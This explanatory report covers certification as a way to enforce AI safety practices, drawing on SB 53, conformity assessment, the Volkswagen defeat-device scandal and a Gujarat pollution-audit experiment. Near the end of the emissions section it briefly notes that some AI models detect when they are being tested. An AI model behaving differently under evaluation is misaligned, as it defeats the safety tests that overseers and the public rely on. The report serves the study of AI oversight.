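# Certification as a means of enforcing safety practices on AI developers

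## What certification is and how a legal mandate works through it

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Governments often build it into law. A statute imposes a duty, private firms check who meets it, and the state fines those that don't or keeps them out of the market. A legal duty enforced this way is a mandate. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have started to extend this arrangement to companies that develop advanced AI. Will these companies adopt safety practices if the law requires them and outside bodies certify compliance?

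A safety practice is something a developer does routinely to make serious harm less likely. Examples include testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, securing its weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model elsewhere), reporting serious incidents to an authority, and naming a person accountable for this work.

California's SB 53 touches on all four, though largely by making companies describe what they do. It requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, to publish a frontier AI framework, which is a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must set out the thresholds the company uses to judge a model dangerous and the protections around unreleased weights.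 Companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the theft of weights as a reportable event if it results in death or injury. The closest the law comes to requiring a named person is a duty to specify internal governance structures, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice take on similar duties. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and its risks before the model goes on the market.

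### The chain of actors

A working certification scheme needs someone to write the standard, someone to certify compliance with it, someone to vouch for the certifier and someone to punish violations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of the best-known standards but leaves certification to independent bodies. Accreditation bodies check that these certifiers are competent and impartial. Accreditation is optional, so in a purely voluntary market unaccredited firms can also issue certificates.

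Outside checking is limited at the top of this chain. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, that accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the rules for accreditors. In some systems, their peers also assess them.

The law determines whose certificates count and what happens to a firm without one. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of radio transmitters, for which the US Federal Communications Commission requires a certificate from a private body it has approved. These bodies must later check samples from suppliers or the market, and report to the Commission each year on what they found and what they did about failures. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, likewise recognises and audits private laboratories that test equipment used at work.

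A certifier acting alone can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but only the state can impose fines or exclusion from the market. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the terms, specifies that a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee by itself.

### Declaring, certifying and approving

That standard and European law both use "conformity assessment" as the general term for showing that something meets its requirements. The demonstration can come from three sources.

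In a self-declaration, the maker states that it complies, and no outsider checks beforehand. Carnahan and Phelps say this generally suits cases where a failure would do little damage, appropriate penalties exist, or somebody can pull bad products off the market. Frontier AI fits at least two of these conditions badly, because the harms in question are catastrophic and nobody can recall model weights once a thief has copied them.

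Third-party certification requires a checker that is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. The ISO/IEC definition is stricter than everyday usage, because an outside consultant's work still counts as the company's own if the company hires the consultant and controls the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on confidential information. Some testing described as third-party may therefore be closer to self-declaration.

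Under direct government approval, the state itself decides whether a product can go on sale. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) calls this licensing or prior approval. Medicines are the familiar case, and the United States made their approval compulsory only after a 1937 drug disaster killed more than 100 people. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could approve frontier AI this way, because they struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. They prefer private auditors under public oversight. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, so they have some stake in private auditing, but the staffing problem is real.

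### What the certificate covers

Certifying a product is different from certifying an organisation's management, but people often confuse the two, especially with ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, warns that the certificate applies to the management system and does not mean that the product itself meets any standard. The AI company Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, which covers how a company manages information security. A customer can infer something from it about access controls but very little about what a given model might do.

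Even a product certificate is only as useful as the standard the product was tested against. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a buyer who wants an electrically safe coffee pot and gets one that passed a standard for the cord, but nobody examined the heating element.

Under an AI statute like SB 53, the developer writes much of its own standard. Clark and Hadfield class such rules as management-based regulation, in which the firm must assess its risks and draw up a plan, and faces a penalty if it has no plan or doesn't follow it. An outsider can then audit the developer, checking whether its claims are true or whether it follows the rules, and issue a report and sometimes a certificate. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer does what its framework promises, while in an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to contain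 the risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) strictly distinguishes the two. For example, if a framework promises one round of dangerous-capability tests a year, a developer that runs one round passes the compliance audit, no matter how many models it releases between rounds.

### Why developers hold back

Some developers adopt safety practices voluntarily. According to Homewood and colleagues, 12 companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, although outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies followed their frameworks. Several pressures discourage developers from adopting safety practices, especially expensive ones.

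Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. Customers who do care about safety cannot reward it, because they cannot tell which developers are careful. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, call qualities that nobody can detect without inside information "Potemkin attributes", and thorough testing before release is one of them. As Brundage and colleagues argue, a careful developer therefore pays for its precautions while a careless rival spends less and makes the same claims. The rival also gains time, because testing slows a release. Clark and Hadfield describe the resulting race as a collective action problem, in which all the companies might accept a delay together that none of them will accept alone.

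Outside review is also expensive, since it takes up staff time and management attention on top of the reviewer's fee. Homewood and colleagues point out that some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review, which could put it out of reach of smaller companies. A firm may also not know that a safety practice exists, though this is much more likely for a small business that adapts somebody else's model than for the few companies at the frontier.

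### A condition for adoption

Economists have a standard way to put these forces together. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by it than by spending their time and resources on something else. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the arithmetic of deterrence: a fine of $1,000 with a one in ten chance of conviction deters, to a first approximation, like a certain loss of $100. Applied to a safety practice under a mandate, this gives a simple condition. A firm adopts the practice if

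c < p × F + m

where c is the cost of the practice, p the chance that somebody finds and reports its absence, F the penalty, and m what the certificate is worth in the market, for example through customers who insist on one.

In an invented example, the practice costs $2 million, the penalty is $10 million, and customers do not care about the certificate, so m is 0. With no certifiers, a small public inspectorate visits one developer in ten and notices the missing practice half the time. Then p is 0.05 and the expected penalty is $0.5 million, so the firm does not adopt the practice. Now suppose the law requires a certifier to examine every developer. A strict certifier, who catches and reports the gap six times in ten, raises p to 0.6 and the expected penalty to $6 million, so the firm adopts. A lenient one, who reports it one time in ten, raises p only to 0.1 and the expected penalty to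 $1 million, so the firm still does not adopt, but it will probably be certified anyway.

The tipping point is p = c/F, which is 0.2 here. A legislature could also make the lenient scheme work by raising the penalty above 20, because doubling F has the same effect in the formula as doubling p. Becker reports, however, a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment, and adds that no prominent theory explained why.

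*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies nearly the same condition to India's data-protection law, again with illustrative figures. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while failing to comply exposes it to a penalty of 2.5 billion and reputational damage worth another billion. At a 15% chance of being caught, the expected loss is 525 million, more than five times the cost of complying. The expected loss would exceed that cost at any chance above about 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

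The Indian example doesn't carry over directly to AI. Its probability p is the chance that a breach happens and that the regulator then detects and punishes it. Catastrophes from AI may be very rare, so if a penalty applies only after one, p could be tiny, and a company that causes one may not survive to pay. Most of the case for certification is that a certifier checks for the missing practice itself, before anything has gone wrong.

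If m exceeds c, a firm adopts without a mandate, and voluntary certification is enough. In a review of management research, Cihon and colleagues report higher compliance under mandatory programmes, though voluntary ones were more cost-effective in some studies.

### What the formula leaves out

The condition assumes that only adopters collect the reward m, but a lenient certifier also gives the certificate to most non-adopters. An adopter ends up with m − c and a non-adopter with (1 − p) × m − p × F, so the condition becomes c < p × (F + m). If the cost stays at 2 and the penalty at 10, the certificate is worth 5, and p is 0.1, the original condition predicts adoption (2 against 6) and the corrected one does not (2 against 1.5). Leniency therefore weakens the incentive from the market reward as well as from the penalty. A certifier who often fails compliant firms also gives them less reason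 to comply, just as Stigler observes that convicting the innocent weakens deterrence.

The value of p depends on decisions by people with their own interests. Stigler insists that an enforcement agency needs incentives to enforce as well as a mandate. This applies even more to a private certifier, which has a reason to be lenient when its next contract depends on the firm it examines. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found this kind of leniency among factory auditors.

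The formula also treats adoption as all or nothing, though real firms may adopt a practice only partly or only on paper. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways a scheme can fail. Firms may hold the certificate without following the practice, or they may follow it faithfully without achieving the intended improvement. No value of p prevents the second failure. Stigler's reasoning also implies that under a flat penalty, a firm that has already committed a small lapse faces no extra penalty for a larger one.

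Firms also respond to each other. A mandate that binds every competitor reduces what a firm loses by delaying for tests, since nobody gains by skipping them. But a mandate can also make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which a weak safety floor for companies that adapt a general-purpose model leaves the final products less safe than no rule would, because the maker of the underlying model can then cut its own spending on safety. This result is theoretical, but the simple condition doesn't account for it. The condition also leaves out firms that have never heard of a practice, or of the duty to follow it, and so never weigh whether to comply.

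Four questions therefore decide how a given scheme is likely to fare.

1. What does the checker check: a product, a management system, or promises that the developer wrote for itself?
2. Who chooses the checker, and who pays?
3. Who checks the checker, and what does a lenient one stand to lose?
4. What do cost and lack of awareness do to uptake, especially among smaller firms?

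## Vehicle emissions: standards, approval tests and cheating

Governments have required certificates for car exhaust for half a century, and economists have measured the effects. In 1952 the chemist A. J. Haagen-Smit discovered that hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides in exhaust contribute to smog. By 1959 engineers knew how to clean exhaust by running it over a catalyst. Carmakers had little reason to fit one, because a catalyst costs money, the harm from smog is spread across everyone, and buyers would not have rewarded them for it. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues), the first comprehensive economic study of exhaust limits, found no evidence that American buyers value their car's air pollution performance or even know it. In the adoption condition c < p × F + m, the market reward m was therefore close to zero, so adoption depended almost entirely on whether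 p × F exceeded c.

### Limits ahead of the technology

Congress created national exhaust limits in 1965, starting with 1968 models, and expanded them substantially in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, claimed that the limits could stop American car production, but the industry developed the catalytic converter, which had not been viable for general use in the 1960s. By the mid-1970s practically every new car needed one to meet the limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the limits, calls them technology-forcing because they can require technology that engineers have proved in a narrow setting but nobody has mass-produced.

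In a converter, exhaust flows over palladium, rhodium and platinum, which turn the pollutants into harmless gases. Lead coats these metals and ruins them, so cars from model year 1975 needed unleaded petrol. The limits themselves were only numbers, in grams per mile, and carmakers could meet them however they liked. Jacobsen and colleagues list the limits for cars, some of which appear here:

| Model years | Carbon monoxide | Hydrocarbons | Nitrogen oxides |
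|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1968 (no limits, typical emissions) | 90 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| 1968–71 | 34 | 4.1 | no limit |
| 1975–76 | 15 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 1981–83 | 3.4 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| 1994–96 | 3.4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2007–16 (ceiling for any one car) | 3.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The EPA enforces the limits through certification. A carmaker may not sell a model in the United States until the agency has certified that it meets them. The EPA therefore doesn't have to look for offenders, because carmakers must submit every model for approval. If a model fails, the carmaker can't sell it anywhere in the country, which costs more than most fines would.

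### What the limits achieved

Jacobsen and colleagues assembled test results for nearly every new car and light truck sold in the United States between 1972 and 2020, and for a sample of about 1,000 cars from model years 1957 to 1971. They also used 65 million records of vehicles already in use, including about 12 million inspections in Colorado and more than 50 million readings from roadside sensors. Since regulation began, new vehicles' emissions per mile of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides have each fallen by more than 99%. Carbon monoxide fell from 83 grams a mile in the 1960s to half a gram in 2020. Carbon dioxide, which these limits do not cover, fell by only 55% between 1957 and 2017.

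Comparisons between vehicles that faced a tighter limit and vehicles that did not yet face it suggest that regulation, rather than ordinary technical progress alone, caused this fall. California limited carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in 1966, two years before the federal government. Emissions of both pollutants fell in 1966 for Californian cars, but only in 1968 for cars elsewhere. Nitrogen oxides, which had no limit at the time, rose slightly. Carmakers evidently knew how to build cleaner cars for the whole country in 1966 but waited until the law required it.

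The researchers express the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in emissions associated with a 1% change in the limit. Their preferred estimate for the 1960s is 0.80, so tightening the limit by 10% lowers emissions by about 8%. This estimate pools two pollutants over a few years. The separate estimates are 0.46 for carbon monoxide and 0.22 for hydrocarbons, and the hydrocarbon estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

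The evidence from the 1990s is firmer. Limits tightened more for light trucks than for cars during that decade, and the researchers could compare millions of inspections. They estimate 0.86 for used vehicles and 0.54 for new ones, and controlling for fuel-economy rules, petrol prices and fuel composition barely changes the result. Allowing trucks to have their own trend lowers the estimate for used vehicles to 0.39, which is still clearly above zero.

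After model year 2000 the limits applied to fleet averages, so the comparison between cars and trucks no longer worked. The researchers instead asked whether a model's certification result, from a short test on a new car, predicts what the same model emits years later. They used only the first Colorado inspection in each series, because people are more likely to manipulate a retest after a failure. The certification result did predict later emissions, with an elasticity of around 0.5, and measurement error accounts for some of the shortfall from 1. This evidence is limited because Colorado's inspections use a shortened version of the same laboratory test, and because the results mainly apply to petrol vehicles, whereas the worst cheating involved diesels.

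Across all the periods, Jacobsen and colleagues attribute between half and all of the long decline to the limits. Certification accompanied the limits throughout, so the estimates measure their combined effect and don't show how much the limits would have achieved without it. The researchers expect that a 99.5% cut imposed in 1970 would have worked less well than the gradual tightening did, so the estimates don't imply that a government can set limits as strict as it likes.

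The emission limits that applied from 2004 to 2016 had benefits 10 to 15 times their costs. But a certificate issued before sale does little to reduce pollution from old cars. In the Colorado data for 2014, vehicles more than ten years old produced 70% to 80% of the air pollution, and the legal checks on used vehicles stop when they are 10 to 15 years old. Tighter limits can make the problem worse, because they raise the price of new cars and drivers keep their old ones longer.

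### Approval in the United States

In the United States, approval starts with the carmaker's own tests. The carmaker groups models that share an engine design and emission controls, then tests a low-mileage car from each group on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. Regulations set the car's speed for every second of the main test, which lasts about half an hour. Four further tests cover highway driving, hard acceleration, air conditioning on a hot day and starting in the cold. The carmaker also ages the emission controls, by driving or in a laboratory, and adds the expected deterioration to the result.

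The maker then applies to the EPA for a certificate of conformity. According to EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*, the agency repeats 10% to 15% of the makers' tests. It picks some vehicles at random and others for features that look risky, such as new technology. If the results hold up, the EPA issues the certificate and the maker may start selling the vehicles.

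Checks continue after the sale. Since 2004, manufacturers have had to test privately owned cars at low and high mileage and report the results. Widespread failures can lead to a recall. According to EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*, the agency also tests used cars itself, usually when they are one to seven years old. Jacobsen and colleagues count 80 million vehicles recalled between 1975 and 2008, about 16% of those sold, though some recalls were for trivial reasons. Recalls are expensive enough that manufacturers leave a margin, and new vehicles typically emit about half of what the limits allow.

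In the American system, carmakers declare their own compliance and the EPA checks it. The EPA does not compete for carmakers' business, so it can be strict without losing customers, and its laboratory is itself accredited. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, found no case among the staff interviewed of pressure to approve an application improperly. The system looks about as good as any on the checker's funding and oversight, but Volkswagen still cheated for years without being caught.

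### Type approval in Europe

The European Union divides the work differently. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), a manufacturer submits a prototype for type approval before selling a new model. Type approval covers safety and production requirements as well as emissions. A technical service, which is a testing body accredited by a national authority, carries out the tests. The manufacturer pays the technical service directly, and the tests may take place on the manufacturer's own premises. The national authority then grants the approval, which is valid across the EU.

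The technical service and the national authority both had reasons to be lenient, since the service was paid by the company it tested and the authority often had a domestic car industry to consider. A lax approval in one country allowed the model onto the roads of all the others. The European Parliament's inquiry into the scandal criticised the lack of checks on cars already sold, and found that the approval authorities had not checked for cheating software.

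The laboratory test, which had barely changed since 1990, also gave makers many ways to improve their results. They could adjust the brakes, choose favourable tyres and tyre pressures, or disconnect the alternator to reduce the load on the engine. As a result, the average certified carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016, while emissions on the road fell by about 9%. Hardly any of this required fraud. Makers had an incentive to improve the test result, and these adjustments were cheaper than improving the car.

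### How the defeat device worked

Carmakers may legally install software that changes how the emission controls work, for instance when the engine is starting or needs protection from damage. American rules require them to disclose and justify every such function. A function that weakens the controls in normal driving without a permitted reason is an illegal defeat device.

Defeat devices are nearly as old as emissions limits. The EPA announced in 1972 that it would refuse to certify cars that had them. It took action against Volkswagen in 1974 for two undisclosed devices on about 25,000 cars, and against General Motors in 1995 over 470,000 vehicles. After cases against Ford and Honda in 1998, it ordered manufacturers to disclose and justify each function. A disclosure rule helps against carelessness and ambiguity, but it doesn't stop a company that is willing to lie.

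Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* says they decided to cheat because they could not build one that would both meet the stricter limit for nitrogen oxides and sell well enough. Their software recognised the published driving pattern of the official test. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, it used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Steering wheel position can reveal a test because a car on rollers covers miles without anyone turning the wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully when the signals matched a test and cut them back on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

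About 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had such software. Those with 3.0-litre engines emitted up to nine times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. When parts began to fail around 2012, engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in the clean mode, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in the dirty mode and switched only when they detected a test. They told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

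Even retesting every model, instead of 10% to 15% of them, could not have caught this, because the agency's laboratory ran the same test as the maker's. The EPA told the Inspector General that it had missed the cheating because diesels were a tiny part of the American car market and did not seem to merit special attention, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and the agency relied entirely on the standard tests for its confirmatory testing. Outside experts told the Inspector General that there had been no clear warning sign, and that everyone had assumed American penalties and the damage to a company's reputation would be enough to deter cheating.

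The cheating came to light after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels on American roads: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The results, published in March 2014, showed that some Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the official test. California's air regulator (CARB) and the EPA began asking questions, and for 18 months Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical faults. The company admitted using the defeat device in September 2015, after the two agencies had demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

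The Justice Department's figures for Volkswagen include $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion to deal with the cars and the harm they had done. Together that is about $34,000 for each affected car in the United States. Nobody at Volkswagen could have known the sum in advance, but the case illustrates that a large F does little to deter cheating when the people deciding believe that p is close to zero. They had good grounds to believe it, because they knew exactly what the test involved.

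### The wider gap in Europe

In Europe, the problem went well beyond one company. The European Commission's own research centre had reported in 2011 that cars emitted much more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. After the scandal, authorities in eight countries retested diesels. Nearly all those built to the two latest standards, Euro 5 and Euro 6, exceeded the limits on the road, some by more than ten times. On average, Euro 5 diesels emitted around 800 milligrams per kilometre against a limit of 180, and early Euro 6 diesels around 450 against a limit of 80. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) finds a smaller average excess, about three times the limit, but it also classes more than 70% of the diesels in its data as non-compliant.

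High emissions on the road do not prove that a car contains a defeat device, because the legal test took place in a laboratory and some makers only exploited loopholes in the test. But the European Parliament's inquiry concluded that most manufacturers had used defeat devices.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues also estimate what compliance would have cost. Large diesels clean their exhaust by injecting a fluid from a separate tank, which must be big enough to last until the next service. The tanks in the cars sold were on average 13 litres too small. At €42 per extra litre, a compliant tank would have added about €550 to the cost of a car, and buyers valued the lost boot space at another €231, so c is roughly €780.

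BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had agreed to keep the tanks small. Their agreement shows another weakness in the adoption condition, which treats p and F as fixed even though firms may lower both by breaking a rule together. None of the firms then stands out to an inspector, no honest competitor has a reason to report the others, and the firms share the blame if they are discovered. A national government may also hesitate to punish its whole car industry. Acting together lowered the three companies' expected penalties by an estimated minimum of €69 million to €345 million, depending on what they would have done separately.

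The companies were largely right to expect weak enforcement. By early 2019 no EU member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules. Volkswagen paid €1 billion and Audi €800 million in Germany, but for unfair economic advantages and poor supervision. The Commission opened proceedings against eight countries, some for having no system of penalties and others for not using theirs or for failing to act on concerns about another manufacturer.

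### Regulation 2018/858 and testing on the road

The EU responded with Regulation 2018/858, adopted in May 2018 and applied since September 2020. The regulation mostly concerns oversight of the bodies that test and approve vehicles. Technical services, which carry out the tests, must pass regular independent audits to keep their status, and the Commission and other member states can challenge that status. The Commission reviews the national approval authorities, tests cars itself, and can start EU-wide recalls. It can also fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle.

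Complying costs about €780 per car, so a €30,000 fine per car that always followed detection would deter cheating if the chance of detection were above 2.6%. That threshold is low, but it holds only if the Commission is willing to impose the maximum fine on every car, and Europe's record of leniency is a reason to doubt that.

Each country must now also check cars that are already on the market. According to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*, the minimum is one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before, and at least a fifth of the checks must test emissions in real driving. A country that registers three million vehicles a year must make at least 75 checks, of which only 15 have to test emissions. Even a few tests can be effective because all cars of a type run much the same software, so testing one well-chosen car can reveal cheating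 in hundreds of thousands of others.

The Commission had also proposed to stop manufacturers from paying technical services directly, but EUbusiness' *Dieselgate* (2017) reports that the final deal between the EU institutions left this out. Manufacturers still pay the services that check their cars, now under closer supervision. It is hard to tell from this case how much harm these payments did. Volkswagen's cars also passed in the United States, where a government laboratory did the checking, so an independent checker with a predictable test was not enough. But nobody in Europe's approval system seems to have had much reason to look for a better test, even after the warning of 2011.

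Separate legislation introduced the better test. Before approval, a car must now drive through town, country and motorway traffic with a portable instrument attached to its exhaust. The road limit for diesels is looser than the laboratory limit, which stayed at 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The Commission first proposed a road limit of 128 milligrams, but the adopted rules allowed 168 for the first years and then 114.4. The test excludes temperatures below minus 7 °C and aggressive driving, so a maker could build a car that is clean only under the tested conditions. Independent groups may now run their own tests, and makers must give them the necessary data, though the cost will probably limit the number of such tests.

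The EPA changed its written rules less. A week after accusing Volkswagen, it told carmakers that it might test any vehicle under any conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use. It now varies the standard tests, invents new ones and measures emissions on the road. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups. The EPA's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2018 that these checks could detect cheating, but noted that the programme had no comprehensive measure of its success.

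Measured results in Europe were better for new cars than for old ones. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had passed the road test, so each had stayed at or below 168 milligrams, compared with the earlier averages of 800 and 450. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the new cars were measured within the test's boundaries and the earlier averages are for ordinary driving. The European Court of Auditors still credits the test with a significant reduction, chiefly because makers had to fit better exhaust treatment to pass it. Recalls of more than ten million older cars had little effect on nitrogen oxides, as far as the limited data show.

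Carmakers kept gaming the rules, and in one case they did so by overstating emissions rather than understating them. The EU planned to set later carbon dioxide targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point for the whole EU fleet, so a higher starting point would make the later targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission examined 114 newly approved vehicles and found that makers had declared emissions about 4.5% higher than the measured values on average, and 15% higher in the worst case. The Commission responded by basing the starting point on measured values.

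### What a measurable target allowed

Most of this was possible because the law limited emissions in grams per mile rather than requiring carmakers to manage pollution responsibly. Congress could demand more than the industry knew how to deliver without telling it what to build, and regulators could tighten the limit every few years. Economists could compare California with the other states and trucks with cars. When a company cheated, the violation could be measured, at up to 40 times the limit, and prosecutors could count the cars involved.

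A numerical emissions limit also gives firms a precise target, and Volkswagen designed cars to meet it in the approval test but not on the road. But the same limit let outsiders discover the cheating, since anyone with a car and the right instrument could measure its emissions under conditions the manufacturer had not chosen.

Frontier AI has no agreed unit of catastrophic risk, and under SB 53 developers largely set their own thresholds. Some AI models detect when they are being tested, as cars with defeat devices do, though no engineer programmed them to. AI testing also lacks the main safeguard of emissions testing, which is that outsiders can check the results themselves. The West Virginia researchers needed three cars and a portable instrument to start the inquiry that exposed Volkswagen, but nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model without the company's permission.

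## Pollution audits in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the auditor

European carmakers pay the bodies that test their cars, but the diesel scandal doesn't show how much that matters. Measuring the effect requires changing how some auditors are hired and paid, leaving the others alone, and independently measuring what they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this for factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, working with the state's environmental regulator, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

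### A strict mandate and cheap audits

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered the more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside body, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie funds evaluations of development programmes, including an experiment on these audits. The audits supplement inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which has about 20,000 plants to monitor.

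An auditor visits the plant three times a year, samples its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the board. On paper, a plant that submits no audit risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and one whose audit shows a violation risks a fine or closure.

The court also tried to keep the auditors honest. The four members of each team must hold degrees in specified sciences, and the team must renew its certification every two years. No team may audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board can decertify a firm that files false reports.

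But each plant still chose and paid its auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants that admitted paying anything paid about 24,000 on average. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer project report by the same researchers, estimates that a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Textile plants, which made up most of the plants studied, were at the top of that range. At the prices charged, many auditors cannot have taken all the required samples. Many of the most reputable auditors said they had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

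The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audit requirement because the board wasn't following up on the audits, but it lost the case.

### The design

In the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, 473 plants had to hire a private audit firm, and the experiment covered all of them. The researchers picked 233 at random for a reformed audit system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before.

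Under the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.

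In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the ordinary plants without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution again at 408 plants.

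### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Ordinary auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and put 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The rechecks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors were apparently choosing figures that would let a plant pass without looking suspiciously low.

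Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because making up a typical figure costs less than measuring the real one. An unusually clean plant therefore got much the same report as a dirty one and could not have used the audit to prove its efforts.

Across all the air and water pollutants, the results were as follows.

| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
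|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as compliant | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the adoption condition, it raised p, the chance that somebody finds and reports a violation. The figures imply that ordinary auditors reported about 35% of readings over the limit, and auditors in the reformed system reported about 86%. These are net rates, because auditors could also have reported violations where the recheck found none.

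Some false reporting survived. For dust, 39% of the reformed readings still fell just below the limit, against 14% in the rechecks.

### The same auditors, behaving differently

One objection is that the reform attracted honest audit firms and left the dishonest ones in the ordinary market. The researchers could test this because some firms, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both systems at the same time.

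These firms reported differently depending on who had hired them. The same auditor was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system than at an ordinary one. The researchers also compared each firm's readings with the rechecks and found a similar pattern, but the sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

Auditors filed false reports at ordinary plants because reporting a violation could lose them the client, while a reputation for leniency brought in new ones. In the reformed system, their fee and next assignment did not depend on pleasing the plant. A lack of skill does not explain the false reports, since the firms had the same qualifications and equipment in both systems. Nor does a general shortage of money, since the extra income from reformed audits would have helped a firm do better work at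 every plant it audited.

This also explains why the court's safeguards had achieved so little. Certification shows that an auditor can measure pollution, but these auditors could already do that. Rotating auditors after three years only moves them to other plants that also choose and pay them.

### How the plants responded

Plants in the reformed system cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine pollutants measured on different scales. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants without separating the two.

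The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% in the ordinary group and about 3 points higher in the reformed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reform made the worst plants pollute less but did not bring many plants into compliance.

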